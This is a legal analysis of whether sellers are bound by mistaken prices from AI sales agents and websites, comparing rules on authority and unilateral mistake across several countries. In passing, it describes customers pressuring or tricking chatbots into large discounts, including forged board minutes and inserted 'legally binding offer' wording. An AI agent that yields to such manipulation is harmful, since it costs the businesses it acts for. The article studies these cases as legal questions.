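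Hinojosa offers the analogy with an employee as protection for customers. It is persuasive for a customer who asks a question and believes the answer, but that customer hardly needs it, because under the tool theory the answer is already the company's own. The analogy matters more as a defence for the seller. A seller whose AI agent is a mere tool cannot plead that the agent lacked permission, because nobody can exceed his own authority. But if the agent is like an employee, the seller can argue that the buyer knew, or should have realised, that it was not allowed to sell at that price.

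### When the buyer has to coax the agent

Persistence alone does not make a buyer's belief in the agent's authority unreasonable. Salespeople often refuse discounts and then grant them, so a customer who hears "that's our best price" may sensibly try again. A shop that installs a haggling chatbot such as Nibble invites customers to do so. The buyer's belief is harder to justify if the agent says it has no power to give discounts and then gives one forty messages later. A human clerk might have phoned the manager in between, but the chatbot may only have read more of the buyer's messages, so the buyer has little reason to think its authority has grown.

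The buyer's belief in the agent's authority must also come from something the seller did. An agent cannot acquire authority just by claiming to have it, or any dishonest clerk could commit his employer to anything. The words "legally binding offer" in the Chevrolet chat are not evidence of authority because they did not come from the dealer. The British customer has a slightly stronger argument, because the shop let its chatbot register orders. But taking orders is not the same as setting prices, and neither retelling mentions anything the owner did to suggest that the chatbot could take 80% off. Even Hinojosa thinks the customer's conduct makes the case easier to resolve.

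A seller can create an appearance of authority without meaning to. A customer of Anthropic's shop who learned that Seymour Cash, its AI chief executive, had approved his discount would have better grounds for believing it was authorized, even though Cash was also software. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter who forged the board minutes had no such grounds, because she knew the board had approved nothing.

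Giacomelli would have the best case. The Toronto dealership let Quinn discuss buybacks with customers, Quinn named the first figure, and Giacomelli's counteroffer was only $837.21 higher. He also thought Quinn was a person. The dealership had given him the impression that whoever was texting him had authority to agree, and he could reasonably believe it.

The test is hardest on buyers who understand language models. A buyer who knows that models tend to make concessions under pressure has less reason to think that a late concession reflects what the seller wants, while a novice might honestly take it for a change of policy. A court that prefers the tool theory can also consider this under the objective test of agreement. But the choice of theory may affect the burden of proof. A buyer who relies on apparent authority must generally show that his belief was reasonable, whereas a seller who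 accepts that the message was its own and pleads mistake must prove the mistake.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, July 2026) still traced companies' liability for their chatbots to a small-claims decision from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel.

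Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and later one back for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90 days. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay, and Moffatt claimed $880.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal mostly allowed the claim. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". His reasoning was the simplest form of the tool theory: the chatbot was just a part of the website, and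 the airline was responsible for everything on it.

Moffatt's claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that reasonable reliance on the information caused a loss. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all of this. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never produced them. The tribunal awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

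The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made an offer, or that Air Canada had agreed by contract to give a refund. The case is easy to misread because the damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, which is roughly what a binding promise of the discount would have been worth.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision matters. A comment published that week, *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), called it a milestone, but only an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Neither side seems to have had a lawyer, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal therefore had no occasion to consider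 whether a language model should be treated differently from older software.

A buyer who extracts a bargain lacks most of what helped Moffatt, who asked a plain question, received a plausible answer and spent money because of it. A buyer who has spent an hour steering a chatbot towards the answer he wants knows how it came about, and would struggle to show that he reasonably relied on it. He may also have lost nothing. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the victim where he would have been without the false statement, and do not normally include the profit he would have made if it had been true. Without the promise of 80% off, the British customer would presumably have placed no order and paid no deposit, and the owner has already returned the deposit.

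## When does one side's mistake undo a contract?

A company that accepts its AI agent's message as its own can still argue that the price in it was a mistake. Lawyers call an error that only one party makes a unilateral mistake. Most such errors leave the contract binding. Courts make exceptions, but these differ so much between countries that the same mispriced sale could bind a seller in Sydney but not in London.

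### The general rule

Suppose a shop owner sells a lamp for £40 and realises that evening that he meant to charge £45. Under the objective test, he still has to hand over the lamp for £40. Similarly, a buyer who assumed the lamp was silver, without anyone telling him so, cannot return it for that reason.

The main reason is that people need to rely on what others say to them. A buyer who has agreed a price may turn down other offers, hire a van or promise the goods to someone else. He could do none of this safely if the seller could cancel by saying he had been mistaken. Such a claim is also easy to invent once prices have risen, and hard to disprove. Lord Justice Denning applied the rule even to a sale of horsebeans in which both sides had misunderstood what they were trading. According to Trans-Lex's summary of his judgment, neither party could use a mistake to make an outwardly complete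 agreement void.

A party worried about a fact can also bargain for protection. *Unilateral Mistake in the English Courts* (Cartwright, 2009) quotes Lord Atkin's view that parties who have honestly agreed on the same terms "must rely on the stipulations of the contract" to protect them from facts they did not know. A buyer who cares whether the lamp is silver can ask the seller to promise that it is. If the seller falsely says it is, the buyer has a claim for misrepresentation and does not need the law of mistake.

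### England

In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a buyer believed the oats he was buying were old, and the seller knew they were new. According to the official headnote, in ICLR's *Smith v. Hughes*, a seller's "passive acquiescence" in the buyer's self-deception does not entitle the buyer to avoid the contract (cancel it because of a defect in how it was made). Mr Justice Blackburn accepted that a "court of morals" might disagree.

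The buyer would have had a better case if he had thought the seller was promising him old oats, and the seller had known he thought so. The two men would then have disagreed about the terms of the contract as well as the oats. English lawyers call this a mistake as to terms, and a wrong price is the most common example.

In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), the sellers offered 30,000 Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they had meant a price per piece. The mistake cut the price to about a third of what they intended, according to E-Law Resources. The trade normally priced skins by the piece, as had the parties in their earlier discussions. The buyer accepted the offer and tried to enforce it. The court held that he must have known it was a mistake, so his acceptance did not create a binding contract.

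The English test has two parts:

1. One party is mistaken about a term of the contract, such as the price.
2. The other party knows of the mistake or ought to know of it.

A buyer has actual knowledge if he knew of the mistake or shut his eyes to the obvious. He has constructive knowledge if he did not know but a reasonable person in his place would have. Mr Justice Aikens's 2008 summary of the rule mentions only mistakes that the other party knows about, but Cartwright reads *Hartog* as covering both kinds of knowledge.

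If both conditions hold, the contract is void, meaning it never existed. According to Cartwright, the buyer cannot enforce the wrong price, but the seller may in some cases be able to hold the buyer to the price the seller intended, if the buyer knew what it was.

Aikens gave his summary in *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*, a case that shows how much depends on the first condition. Louis Dreyfus had bought a cargo of liquefied petroleum gas from Statoil and owed it demurrage, which is compensation for keeping a ship too long. Statoil's senior demurrage analyst did not read the shipowners' papers carefully and calculated the claim as if unloading had finished on 13 October 2006, when it had finished on 24 October. His counterpart at Dreyfus noticed the error, discussed it with colleagues and decided to say nothing. The companies settled for a little over $100,000, then made a second agreement for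 nearly $540,000 when Statoil discovered the error.

Aikens held that the mistake did not undo the first settlement, even though Dreyfus had known about it all along. Both companies had agreed on the same sum. Statoil accepted that sum because of the unloading date, but the date was not a term of the settlement. Statoil recovered the larger sum only because the second agreement was also binding and replaced the first.

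Statoil had also appealed to equity, a body of rules that separate English courts once developed to soften the common law. New Law Journal's *Equity—Mistake—Unilateral mistake* (2008) reports that the court held that equity gives no power to rescind, or set aside, a contract because one party was mistaken about an assumption that never became a term. The Court of Appeal had already refused such relief where both parties shared a mistake, and Aikens could not see why one party's mistake should be treated more generously. He said he would have refused to help Statoil anyway, because the error was entirely due to its analyst's carelessness.

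Cartwright considers the decision orthodox but doubts that it is right for everyone. Commercial companies can be expected to check their own figures, but it is less obvious that a party should always be free to exploit a mistake he knows to be fundamental. He describes an alternative in the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules written by scholars. It would also give a remedy for known mistakes of fact, unless the mistake was inexcusable or the mistaken party had taken the risk of it.

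The distinction between mistakes about terms and mistakes about facts is hard to apply to AI sellers. If a shop means to charge £600 for a desk but its website shows £60, the mistake is about a term. If the shop chooses to ask £60 because it has not recognised the desk as an antique, the mistake is about a fact, and a buyer who spots the antique may keep quiet. Anthropic's Claudius sold metal cubes below cost because it had not done its research. A human shopkeeper who did the same would have meant the price he quoted, and *Statoil* suggests that he would have to honour it even if the customer knew the wholesale price. The Toronto chatbot's offer for the BMW is harder to classify. According to the sales manager, the dealership had never intended to offer that figure, which sounds like a mistake about terms if the dealership's intention is the one that counts.

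### Australia

In the leading Australian case, Johnson gave Taylor an option to buy about ten acres of land for $15,000, and Taylor exercised it, as Case Judgments' *Taylor v Johnson (1983)* recounts. Johnson had thought the price was $15,000 an acre, or about $150,000 in all. The High Court of Australia allowed Johnson to rescind the contract.

Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Taylor v Johnson [1983] HCA 5* (1983) gives the test in the words of three of the judges. It has three parts:

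1. One party enters into a written contract under a serious mistake about what it says on a fundamental term.
2. The other party is aware of circumstances indicating that the first is making some such mistake.
3. The other party deliberately sets out to ensure that the first does not discover it.

This rule is harder on sellers than the English one. A buyer who honestly failed to notice an obvious pricing error would lose under *Hartog*, but here he would keep his contract because he meets neither the second nor the third condition. Even a buyer who did notice could argue that he only placed an order and did nothing to keep the seller from discovering the mistake. His argument would be weaker if he had changed the subject whenever the agent offered to check the price with a colleague.

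Later cases help show what counts as deliberately keeping the other party ignorant. In a 1989 decision excerpted in Alexi's *Can a rescission clause in a contract be rescinded?*, a British Columbia judge read *Taylor v Johnson* as also covering a party who sees signs of a mistake and avoids finding out more. The law firm Gadens describes an Australian dispute over rent from a tower lease, in which one party had repeatedly asked whether the rent was prepaid. As soon as the contract arrived, his solicitor wrote to the other side to confirm that rent would be adjusted at settlement. The judge called this a "gotcha" letter and let the other party, Ms Olcorn, rescind.

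In Australia, a contract of this kind is voidable rather than void, so it stands until the mistaken party sets it aside. Singapore's courts have combined the two approaches, treating a contract as void if the buyer actually knew of the mistake and as potentially voidable in equity if he only ought to have known.

### The United States

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts is not a statute, but state courts often adopt its rules. Section 153 lets a party avoid a contract for unilateral mistake if:

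1. when the contract was made, the party was mistaken about a basic assumption on which he made it;
2. the mistake has a material effect on the exchange that is adverse to him;
3. he does not bear the risk of the mistake; and
4. either enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it.

Under section 154, which explains the third condition, a party bears the risk if the contract assigns it to him, if he knew his information was limited but treated it as good enough, or if a court finds it reasonable in the circumstances to put the risk on him.

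The word "or" in the fourth condition makes this test easier for sellers to meet than the English one. If the bargain is harsh enough, a seller can escape the contract even when the buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake. The first Restatement did not allow this, and the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether to allow it in *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001, on Justia).

On 26 April 1997 a car dealer, Lexus of Westminster, advertised a 1995 Jaguar in a local newspaper for $25,995. The dealer wanted $37,995 for that car and had told the newspaper to replace it in the advertisement with a 1994 Jaguar priced at $25,995. The newspaper changed the price but not the description. Brian Donovan looked at other 1995 Jaguars, which cost $8,000 to $10,000 more than the advertised price, and went to see this one the next day. It had high mileage, worn tyres and what looked like rust. When he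 said the price looked very good, a salesperson replied that a Lexus dealer might well sell a Jaguar for less than a Jaguar dealer would.

Donovan said he would take it for $26,000, and then showed the salesperson the advertisement. "That's a mistake," the salesperson said. The sales manager apologised, offered to pay for Donovan's fuel, time and effort, and later quoted him $37,016. Donovan insisted on the advertised price and sued.

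The judges first held that there was a contract. California law forbids car dealers to refuse to sell a car at its advertised price, so a reader could reasonably take this advertisement, unlike most, as an offer. They also accepted the trial judge's finding that Donovan had not known of the mistake. The dealer could therefore win only if enforcing the price would be unconscionable.

The size of the error was easy to establish, since the dealer would have received $12,000, or 32%, less than it intended. The court had released building contractors from bids with proportionally smaller errors. In 1951 it released a contractor whose bid was 28% too low because it had left out an item worth $301,769. In 1960 it released another whose bid was only about 7% too low, even though he had assured the other side that his figures were right.

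The dealer's carelessness did not stop it from undoing the contract either. Nobody had checked a proof of the revised advertisement, which the Court of Appeal had called negligent. But most mistakes can be avoided with enough care, so a rule that excluded careless people would help almost nobody. Under section 157 of the Restatement, carelessness bars relief only if it amounts to a failure to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. The dealer had made an honest, isolated error. It normally reviewed proofs, and when it found a wrong price, it told its sales staff and posted the advertisement on a notice board with the error circled in red.

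For much the same reasons, the court did not think it reasonable to put the risk of the mistake on the dealer. The contract did not assign that risk to the dealer, and the dealer had not knowingly acted on limited information. If the ban on refusing an advertised price also took away the defence of mistake, a misprint could force a dealer to sell a $75,000 car for $75. At trial, the judge asked Donovan whether somebody could buy a million-dollar yacht for a thousand dollars if a printer dropped some zeros, and he said yes.

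The remaining question was unconscionability, which usually requires both an unfair process and a one-sided result. Here the court treated the mistake itself as the surprise that made the process unfair, so a harsh result was enough. The dealer had paid $35,000 for the car and would have lost more than $9,000 on the sale, while Donovan would have gained $12,000 simply by offering the advertised price. The car later sold for $38,399, which suggests the intended price was close to its real value.

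Four judges took this view and two dissented. Justice Werdegar objected that the dealer had never asked to rescind the contract and that neither side had argued unconscionability at trial. She thought the sale would probably have made little difference to the dealer financially. Her main complaint was procedural, but her point about hardship is fair. A $9,000 loss is unpleasant for a car dealer but not ruinous, and another court could easily require greater hardship before releasing a business from a bargain with a blameless customer.

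An AI seller could rely on much of *Donovan*, but two parts of the reasoning could count against the seller. In the 1951 case the court distinguished clerical errors from errors of judgment. Someone who misjudges a price gets the deal he meant to make, but someone who miscopies a figure would have to perform "an agreement he had no intention of making". An agent that drops a zero has made something like a clerical error. But if a shop leaves pricing to its agent and the agent grants a foolish discount to a persistent customer, that looks more like an error of judgment.

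The other difficulty is that the shop owner may bear the risk of the mistake. If he knows that his agent sometimes gives away stock and still lets it close sales unchecked, he may be treating limited knowledge as sufficient. He would also struggle to argue that the next bad price was an isolated error. The owner of the British shop could at least have pointed to six months without trouble.

### Germany

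German law starts from the mistaken party's declaration and not from what the other side knew. University of Texas School of Law's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, a translation of the Civil Code, contains the rules in sections 119 to 122. A party can avoid a contract if:

1. he was mistaken about the content of his declaration, or did not intend to make a declaration with that content at all;
2. he would not have made it if he had known the true position and considered the matter rationally; and
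3. he avoids it promptly after learning of the mistake.

Section 120 applies the same rule when a person or facility transmitting the declaration garbles it. Section 119 also covers mistakes about important characteristics of a person or thing.

The seller can avoid the contract even if the buyer knew nothing of the mistake and the seller was careless, but only for certain kinds of mistake. Teaching notes from the University of Trier distinguish errors in making the declaration, such as misspeaking or miswriting, from errors in the reasons for making it, which are mostly irrelevant. A shop can avoid the sale if it types €60 instead of €600, but generally not if it deliberately asks €60 because it overlooked a rise in its supplier's prices. This is close to the English distinction between terms and facts.

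A seller who avoids the contract must compensate the buyer under section 122 for losses suffered by trusting that the declaration was valid. These reliance losses do not include the profit the buyer hoped to make. Suppose a buyer purchases a €600 wardrobe for €60 and spends €80 on a van to collect it. He gets back the €60 and the €80, but not the €540 he would have saved.

The compensation also cannot exceed what the contract was worth to the buyer. If the bargain would have saved him only €20, he recovers €20 of the €80. If he knew of the mistake or was negligent in not knowing, he recovers nothing for his losses. His knowledge does not affect whether the seller can undo the contract.

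If German law had governed the sale of the Jaguar, the dealer could probably have avoided the contract because the newspaper had garbled its instructions. Unless Donovan should have noticed the error, the dealer would then have had to cover his fuel and other costs of relying on the price, which is roughly what the sales manager offered him at the dealership.

### The systems compared

The table assumes that the seller has made a mistake about the price itself.

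| | Must the buyer have known? | Does the seller's carelessness matter? | What does the buyer recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Yes, or he ought to have known | It did not stop the sellers in *Hartog* | Any money he paid, but not the bargain |
| Australia | He must have been aware of signs of a mistake and deliberately kept the seller from discovering it | It is not part of the test in *Taylor v Johnson* | Any money he paid, once the seller rescinds |
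| United States (Restatement) | No, if enforcement would be unconscionable; otherwise he must have had reason to know or have caused the mistake | Only if the seller failed to act in good faith and deal fairly | Any money he paid; in California a court may add compensation |
| Germany | No | No, but the seller pays the buyer's reliance losses | Any money he paid and his reliance losses, up to the value of the bargain; no reliance losses if he knew or should have known |

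A buyer who doesn't know the price is wrong keeps the bargain in England and Australia. In Germany he loses it but recovers his expenses. In California he may lose it if the error is large, and the court decides whether to compensate him. A buyer who knows the price is wrong has a serious argument for keeping the bargain only in Australia, and only if he did nothing to hide the mistake.

### When the goods have gone

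If a shop discovers its mistake before it sends the goods, it seldom matters whether the contract is void or voidable, because either way the shop keeps the goods and returns the money. After delivery, who owns the goods can depend on whether the contract was void or voidable.

Suppose a shop mistakenly sells a £2,000 camera for £200. The buyer notices the error, takes delivery and resells the camera for £1,500 to a colleague who doesn't know about the error. If the first sale was void, as under *Hartog*, the buyer never owned the camera and normally couldn't pass ownership to the colleague. The shop can claim the camera or its value from the colleague, who then has to recover his £1,500 from the buyer. If the sale was only voidable, the buyer owned the camera until the shop set the sale aside. If the colleague paid in good faith before that happened, he keeps the camera, and the shop must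 pursue the buyer for the money.

The colleague is equally innocent in both cases, but whether he keeps the camera depends on dealings between two other people. Teaching material from Oxford University Press criticises the law on mistaken identity on similar grounds, arguing that the distinction between void and voidable contracts does not openly weigh the mistaken party's defective consent against the innocent third party's need for security.

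In Germany, avoidance makes the contract void from the start, but this does not always undo a resale. German law treats the sale and the transfer of ownership as separate transactions, so if the shop avoids only the sale, the camera may now belong to the colleague. Under section 142, anyone who knew or ought to have known that a transaction could be avoided is treated as if they knew or ought to have known that it was invalid. If the colleague had seen the original order and realised that the price was an error, he could not easily claim to have bought in good faith.

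A voidable contract stands until the seller acts to end it, so delay is risky. German law requires the seller to avoid the contract promptly, and a seller who confirms the contract loses the right to avoid it. A shop that learns from its agent's chat log that it has sold a sofa for €20, and then ships the sofa, may well have confirmed the sale. California also requires prompt notice. The majority in *Donovan* thought the dealer had given it by explaining the mistake, refusing to sell and offering to pay Donovan's costs, but the dissenters did not think this amounted to rescission.

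## How have courts treated pricing errors on websites and apps?

Online shops accidentally posted absurd prices long before they had AI sales agents, and some buyers sued when the shops refused to deliver. In the leading case, from Singapore, the buyers lost because they knew the price was a mistake. If a buyer suspected nothing, a court may instead have to decide what the company had promised.

### The S$66 printer

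On 8 January 2003, employees of a company related to the Singapore online seller Digilandmall were learning a new tool for changing prices in bulk. They practised on a real product, a Hewlett Packard colour laser printer for offices that sold for S$3,854. They gave it made-up figures, including 55 as the description and 66 as the price. At about 3.36 p.m. one of them, Samuel Teo, mistakenly uploaded the figures to a live website instead of a test site. The software copied them to two more websites, both run by Digilandmall.

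Nobody at Digilandmall noticed the pricing error for nearly five days. At about 9.15 a.m. on 13 January, a customer asked whether the price was right, and the company took the printer off sale. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Digilandmall refused to deliver any, and six buyers, who were friends, sued. They had ordered 1,606 printers between about 2 and 4.30 that morning, and would have paid S$105,996 for goods worth S$6,189,524.

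Digilandmall first argued that it had made no contracts. V K Rajah, the judge in the Singapore High Court, disagreed. Each order had triggered an automatic message headed "Successful Purchase Confirmation from HP online", and he held that this was an acceptance and that the company was responsible for software it had programmed itself. He took the words "call to enquire", which appeared next to the printer's availability, to refer to the delivery date, so they did not help the company. The buyers would win unless Digilandmall could rely on its mistake, which depended on what the buyers had known.

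The evidence was strongest against Chwee Kin Keong, a former banker. A friend told him about the printers in an online chat and guessed that somebody had posted the wrong price. Chwee replied, "damn don't tell me they realised their error already". He said he would buy "as many as I can!" and ordered 100. About an hour later he emailed 54 friends and business associates, saying he did not know whether the price was an error or whether HP would honour it, and added, "No harm trying right?" In court he said he had been in a light-hearted mood and nobody should take the chat literally. Rajah accepted that some of the chat was banter but found that it also showed what Chwee really thought.

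The other five denied knowing of any mistake, so the judge had to infer their knowledge largely from what they did. One was a tax accountant who ordered 180 printers in five batches. He had searched online for the printer's resale value and found it cost about $3,000. His lawyer said he had been too preoccupied with the profit to think about a mistake. Rajah called this "an inane argument", because the accountant could not estimate his profit without finding out the true price.

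The biggest buyer searched too and found a usual price of about US$2,000. He ordered 10 printers, then 150, then 300 and another 300, all within 80 minutes. He also woke his brother, who told him to order some for him too, so he ordered 330 for his brother. The brother had left everything to the buyer, so the court treated the brother as knowing whatever the buyer knew.

Another of the friends, a practising lawyer, ordered 100 printers. He said he had assumed that the model was obsolete and the shop was clearing its stock. Rajah asked what he would have done with 100 obsolete office printers.

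The remaining buyer had the best case. He thought the description "55" was odd, so he checked Digilandmall's other website, which also showed S$66. He said he took this as confirmation that the price was right. Later that day he phoned the company to check his orders, but nobody called him back. Rajah did not believe the buyer's doubts had gone away, since his searches had shown him the usual price. Rajah dismissed all six claims and described the case as "predatory pack hunting" rather than bargain hunting.

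### Knowing, suspecting and failing to notice

Rajah thought that a contract was void if the buyer knew of the mistake or ought to have known of it. In January 2005 the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that the buyers should lose, but it replaced his single rule with two. A buyer now falls into one of three positions:

1. He had actual knowledge of the mistake. The contract is void at common law.
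2. He had only constructive knowledge, but he also behaved unconscionably, for example by deliberately keeping his suspicions from the seller. The contract is voidable in equity, so a court may set it aside.
3. He carelessly failed to realise that there might be a mistake. The contract stands, because the parties to a contract do not owe each other a duty of care.

The second rule is narrower than the phrase "constructive knowledge" suggests. The court held that nobody can act unconscionably without knowing the facts that make his conduct wrong, so it is not enough that a reasonable person would have suspected a mistake. In practice the rule seems to apply to buyers who suspected a mistake but did not know there was one.

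One reason for having two rules was to protect people who innocently buy the goods from the first buyer. Under the equitable rule, a court can consider their position and attach conditions when it sets the contract aside.

The judges admitted that the line between actual and constructive knowledge can be fine. They had "some slight reservation", for example, about the finding that the buyer who had phoned Digilandmall actually knew of the mistake, but no doubt that he suspected one. They thought he should have waited until the morning and checked before he ordered, so he would have lost under either rule.

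Singapore is also stricter with buyers than Australia appears to be. The Singapore judges doubted that a buyer must deliberately set out to hide the mistake, as in *Taylor v Johnson*, and thought that consciously deciding to say nothing could be enough. A customer in Singapore who realises that an AI sales agent has probably misplaced a decimal point, and pays without mentioning it, could therefore lose his bargain.

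Neither court had to decide what would have happened to the other 778 buyers. Rajah suggested that somebody who bought a product for his own use might be in a different position. But he thought that in cases of mass error, where a buyer could discover the mistake with a simple search on the same screen, the buyer might have to prove that he did not know about it. This second suggestion fits less well with the appeal ruling, which protects a buyer who was merely careless.

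### A price changed by software

A person put the wrong figures on the website in the Singapore case, but software caused the error in a German case that the Federal Court of Justice decided in 2005 (VIII ZR 79/04). An employee entered the correct price for a laptop, and the software changed it to a lower one on the way to the seller's website. A customer ordered the laptop at that lower price, and the court let the seller avoid the contract.

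The court treated the software fault much like a slip of the pen. The seller made its binding declaration only when it accepted the order, but the wrong price was still in the system then, so the error affected the acceptance too.

An AI sales agent can make a similar error. If a shop's price list has a desk at £600 and the agent quotes £60, the shop can show the correct price that the agent misquoted. The comparison is weaker if the shop told the agent to negotiate and the agent gave way to a persistent customer, because the shop never entered a correct final price for the agent to misquote.

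### Two jackpots

In two English online gambling cases, customers relied on a wrong display without having planned to exploit it. The software showed a prize rather than a price, but the cases still bear on AI sellers because in both, a company refused to honour what its software had shown a customer.

In October 2020 Corrine Durber was playing a game called Wild Hatter on the Paddy Power website. She reached the second stage, where she clicked a button to spin a wheel. The wheel stopped at the "Monster Jackpot" of £1,097,132.71, which lit up on her screen. Paddy Power paid her £20,265.14, the amount of the "Daily Jackpot".

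The company explained that a random number generator had chosen the Daily Jackpot as soon as she started to play, so spinning the wheel made no difference. Seven weeks earlier, somebody working for its supplier had mistakenly swapped the two jackpots while changing the animations. The error affected 14 plays before the company discovered it.

In *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (2025), Mr Justice Ritchie in the High Court gave judgment for Durber without a full trial. Under the game's rules, players spun the wheel "to determine which of the offered jackpot tiers will be won". He read this as a promise that the wheel on the screen would decide the prize. The company argued that the rules merely described the entertainment, but the rules did not mention the random number generator or any later check of the result. The company also relied on terms elsewhere on the website that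 made its own records decisive, but under the contract the game's rules took precedence over those terms.

Joan Parker-Grennan was less successful in her claim over a National Lottery game run by Camelot. Players had to match one of their own numbers to a winning number. Her screen showed two 15s, flashing in green circles, and a message that she had won £10. But a coding error had also put two matching 1s on the screen, which did not flash and were worth £1 million. She took a screenshot and rang Camelot before clicking "Finish", according to New Law Journal's *Lottery appeal dismissed but may spin consumer rethink* (2024).

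Parker-Grennan argued that she had followed the on-screen instruction to match any of the winning numbers. She lost in the High Court and again in the Court of Appeal, in *Parker-Grennan v Camelot UK Lotteries Limited* (2024). Under Camelot's rules, its computer determined the outcome when the player bought the game, the winning pair would flash, and a message would state the prize. The computer's result, the flashing numbers and the message all indicated a prize of £10.

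Mishcon de Reya's *A tale of two jackpots* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the cases, attributes the different results to the wording of the contracts. The screens also differed. Durber's gave her no reason to think she had won less than the Monster Jackpot, while Parker-Grennan's displayed a £10 win. The Court of Appeal said that Camelot might have had trouble relying on its terms if the final screen had announced £1 million with flashing lights. Ritchie thought this was more or less what had happened to Durber.

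Unilateral mistake was not among the issues he listed. It would have been difficult for the company to prove, since English law requires that the customer knew or ought to have known of the mistake. A player who wins a million pounds in a game that offers that prize has less reason to suspect an error than a buyer who knows what office printers cost and sees one for S$66.

In a third gambling case, *Longley v PPB* (2022), the company made the error but the customer noticed it. The customer phoned in a bet of £1,300 each way on a horse. While staff were getting approval for it, one of them misstated the stake as £13,000. An employee read the larger figure back to him and he agreed. The horse won, and the company paid his winnings but then took them back. He sued for more than £250,000. As Ritchie summarises the decision, the judge found that the customer knew the company did not mean to propose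 a bigger bet, because bookmakers do not do that, so the two sides had never agreed on £13,000.

*Longley* is probably the closest of these cases to one where an AI agent misstates a figure in conversation. If a customer asks for 10% off and the agent replies "90% off, agreed", the customer has good reason to think the agent has made a mistake.

The jackpot cases are more useful when the agent and the shop's checkout give different prices. A shop that tells customers "our assistant will set your price" has made a promise similar to the one in Durber's game. If the shop says that customers pay the price shown at the checkout, and the checkout shows the full price, the buyer's position is closer to Parker-Grennan's. The same is true of the British shop's customer, whose discount code the checkout rejected.

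### Mistaken air fares

Airlines sometimes sell tickets for a tiny fraction of the normal fare because somebody has left out a zero or a surcharge. In the United States, the Department of Transportation forbids airlines to raise the price of a ticket after a customer has bought it, which at first seemed to protect mistaken fares too. In a 2015 notice, however, the department said it would not enforce the ban against an airline that cancelled such a ticket if the airline showed that the fare was a mistake, refunded the ticket, and reimbursed passengers for reasonable expenses they had incurred in reliance on it, such as a hotel booking they could not cancel.

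The department said this policy was temporary and would last until it made a specific rule on mistaken fares. The policy covered only what the department would punish, not whether a passenger had a valid contract. As in German law, the company can withdraw from the sale but must cover the customer's costs from relying on it. This works well for a family that has booked a hotel, but it does not discourage people from buying mistaken fares on purpose, since they risk very little.

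### Evidence of knowledge in a chat log

Buyers rarely admit that they knew a price was wrong. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that a judge may infer actual knowledge from all the circumstances if the buyer was probably aware of the mistake. The evidence includes what a reasonable person would have realised, as well as the buyer's own experience and habits. The judges in *Digilandmall* looked at the size of the discount, the quantities, the price searches, the plans to resell and the haste, none of which was enough by itself.

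A chat log can supply some of the same evidence. But Chwee wrote his most damaging messages to a friend and did not expect the seller to read them. A customer talking to an AI sales agent is writing to the seller and may take care to sound innocent, so his messages to other people may reveal more.

The size of the discount is often easier to judge in a chat than on a web page, because the agent has usually quoted a higher price first. A customer who has watched the price of a desk fall from £600 to £60 cannot say he did not know what the shop normally charges. But unlike the printer buyers, he can explain the drop, since prices are supposed to fall when people haggle. A court would probably look for the point at which ordinary concessions gave way to an absurd one. It might also ask who first suggested the reason for the low price. The customer could reasonably believe the agent if it volunteered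 that the desk was an end-of-line model, but he learned nothing if it merely agreed with his own suggestion.

Large orders counted against the printer buyers. Only 11 of the 784 ordered more than 50 printers, and the six friends were prominent among them. In a negotiation, however, sellers often give discounts for quantity, so it matters whether the buyer mentions the quantity before or after hearing the price. A café owner who asks for a price on 40 chairs and receives a surprisingly low one has done nothing odd. It looks worse if he asks about one chair, is offered it for £3 and immediately asks for 40.

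Price checks can also help either side's case. Many customers look up competitors' prices before they bargain, and telling the agent that another shop charges £550 is a normal way to ask for a discount. But the message proves that the customer knew roughly what the desk was worth when he accepted £60. The seller's log doesn't record searches in another browser tab, so the seller would have to get evidence of them from the buyer.

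A customer who doubts a price may ask the agent whether it is correct. This is better than staying silent, particularly if he asks before he pays, but the agent's answer comes from the same software that made the error. The judges gave little weight to one printer buyer's reliance on a second website that he knew was related to the first. A customer who asks for a human employee and waits for the answer has a much stronger claim to have acted honestly.

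The conversation will seldom show that a customer plans to resell the goods, unless he asks for delivery to a warehouse or for invoices in a company's name. The Court of Appeal accepted that wanting to make a profit does not prove that a buyer knew of a mistake. A plan to resell is still relevant, because a reseller has to know what the goods will fetch and so can less easily say that he had no idea of their value.

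Haste is harder to interpret. The printer buyers placed repeated orders in the middle of the night, and Rajah thought they were trying to finish before the seller corrected the price. A chat log records exact times, but many businesses use chatbots so that customers can buy at night. An agent may also tell customers that an offer expires in ten minutes, which would explain a quick purchase. Haste is more suspicious if the customer had been chatting without hurry until the price dropped sharply.

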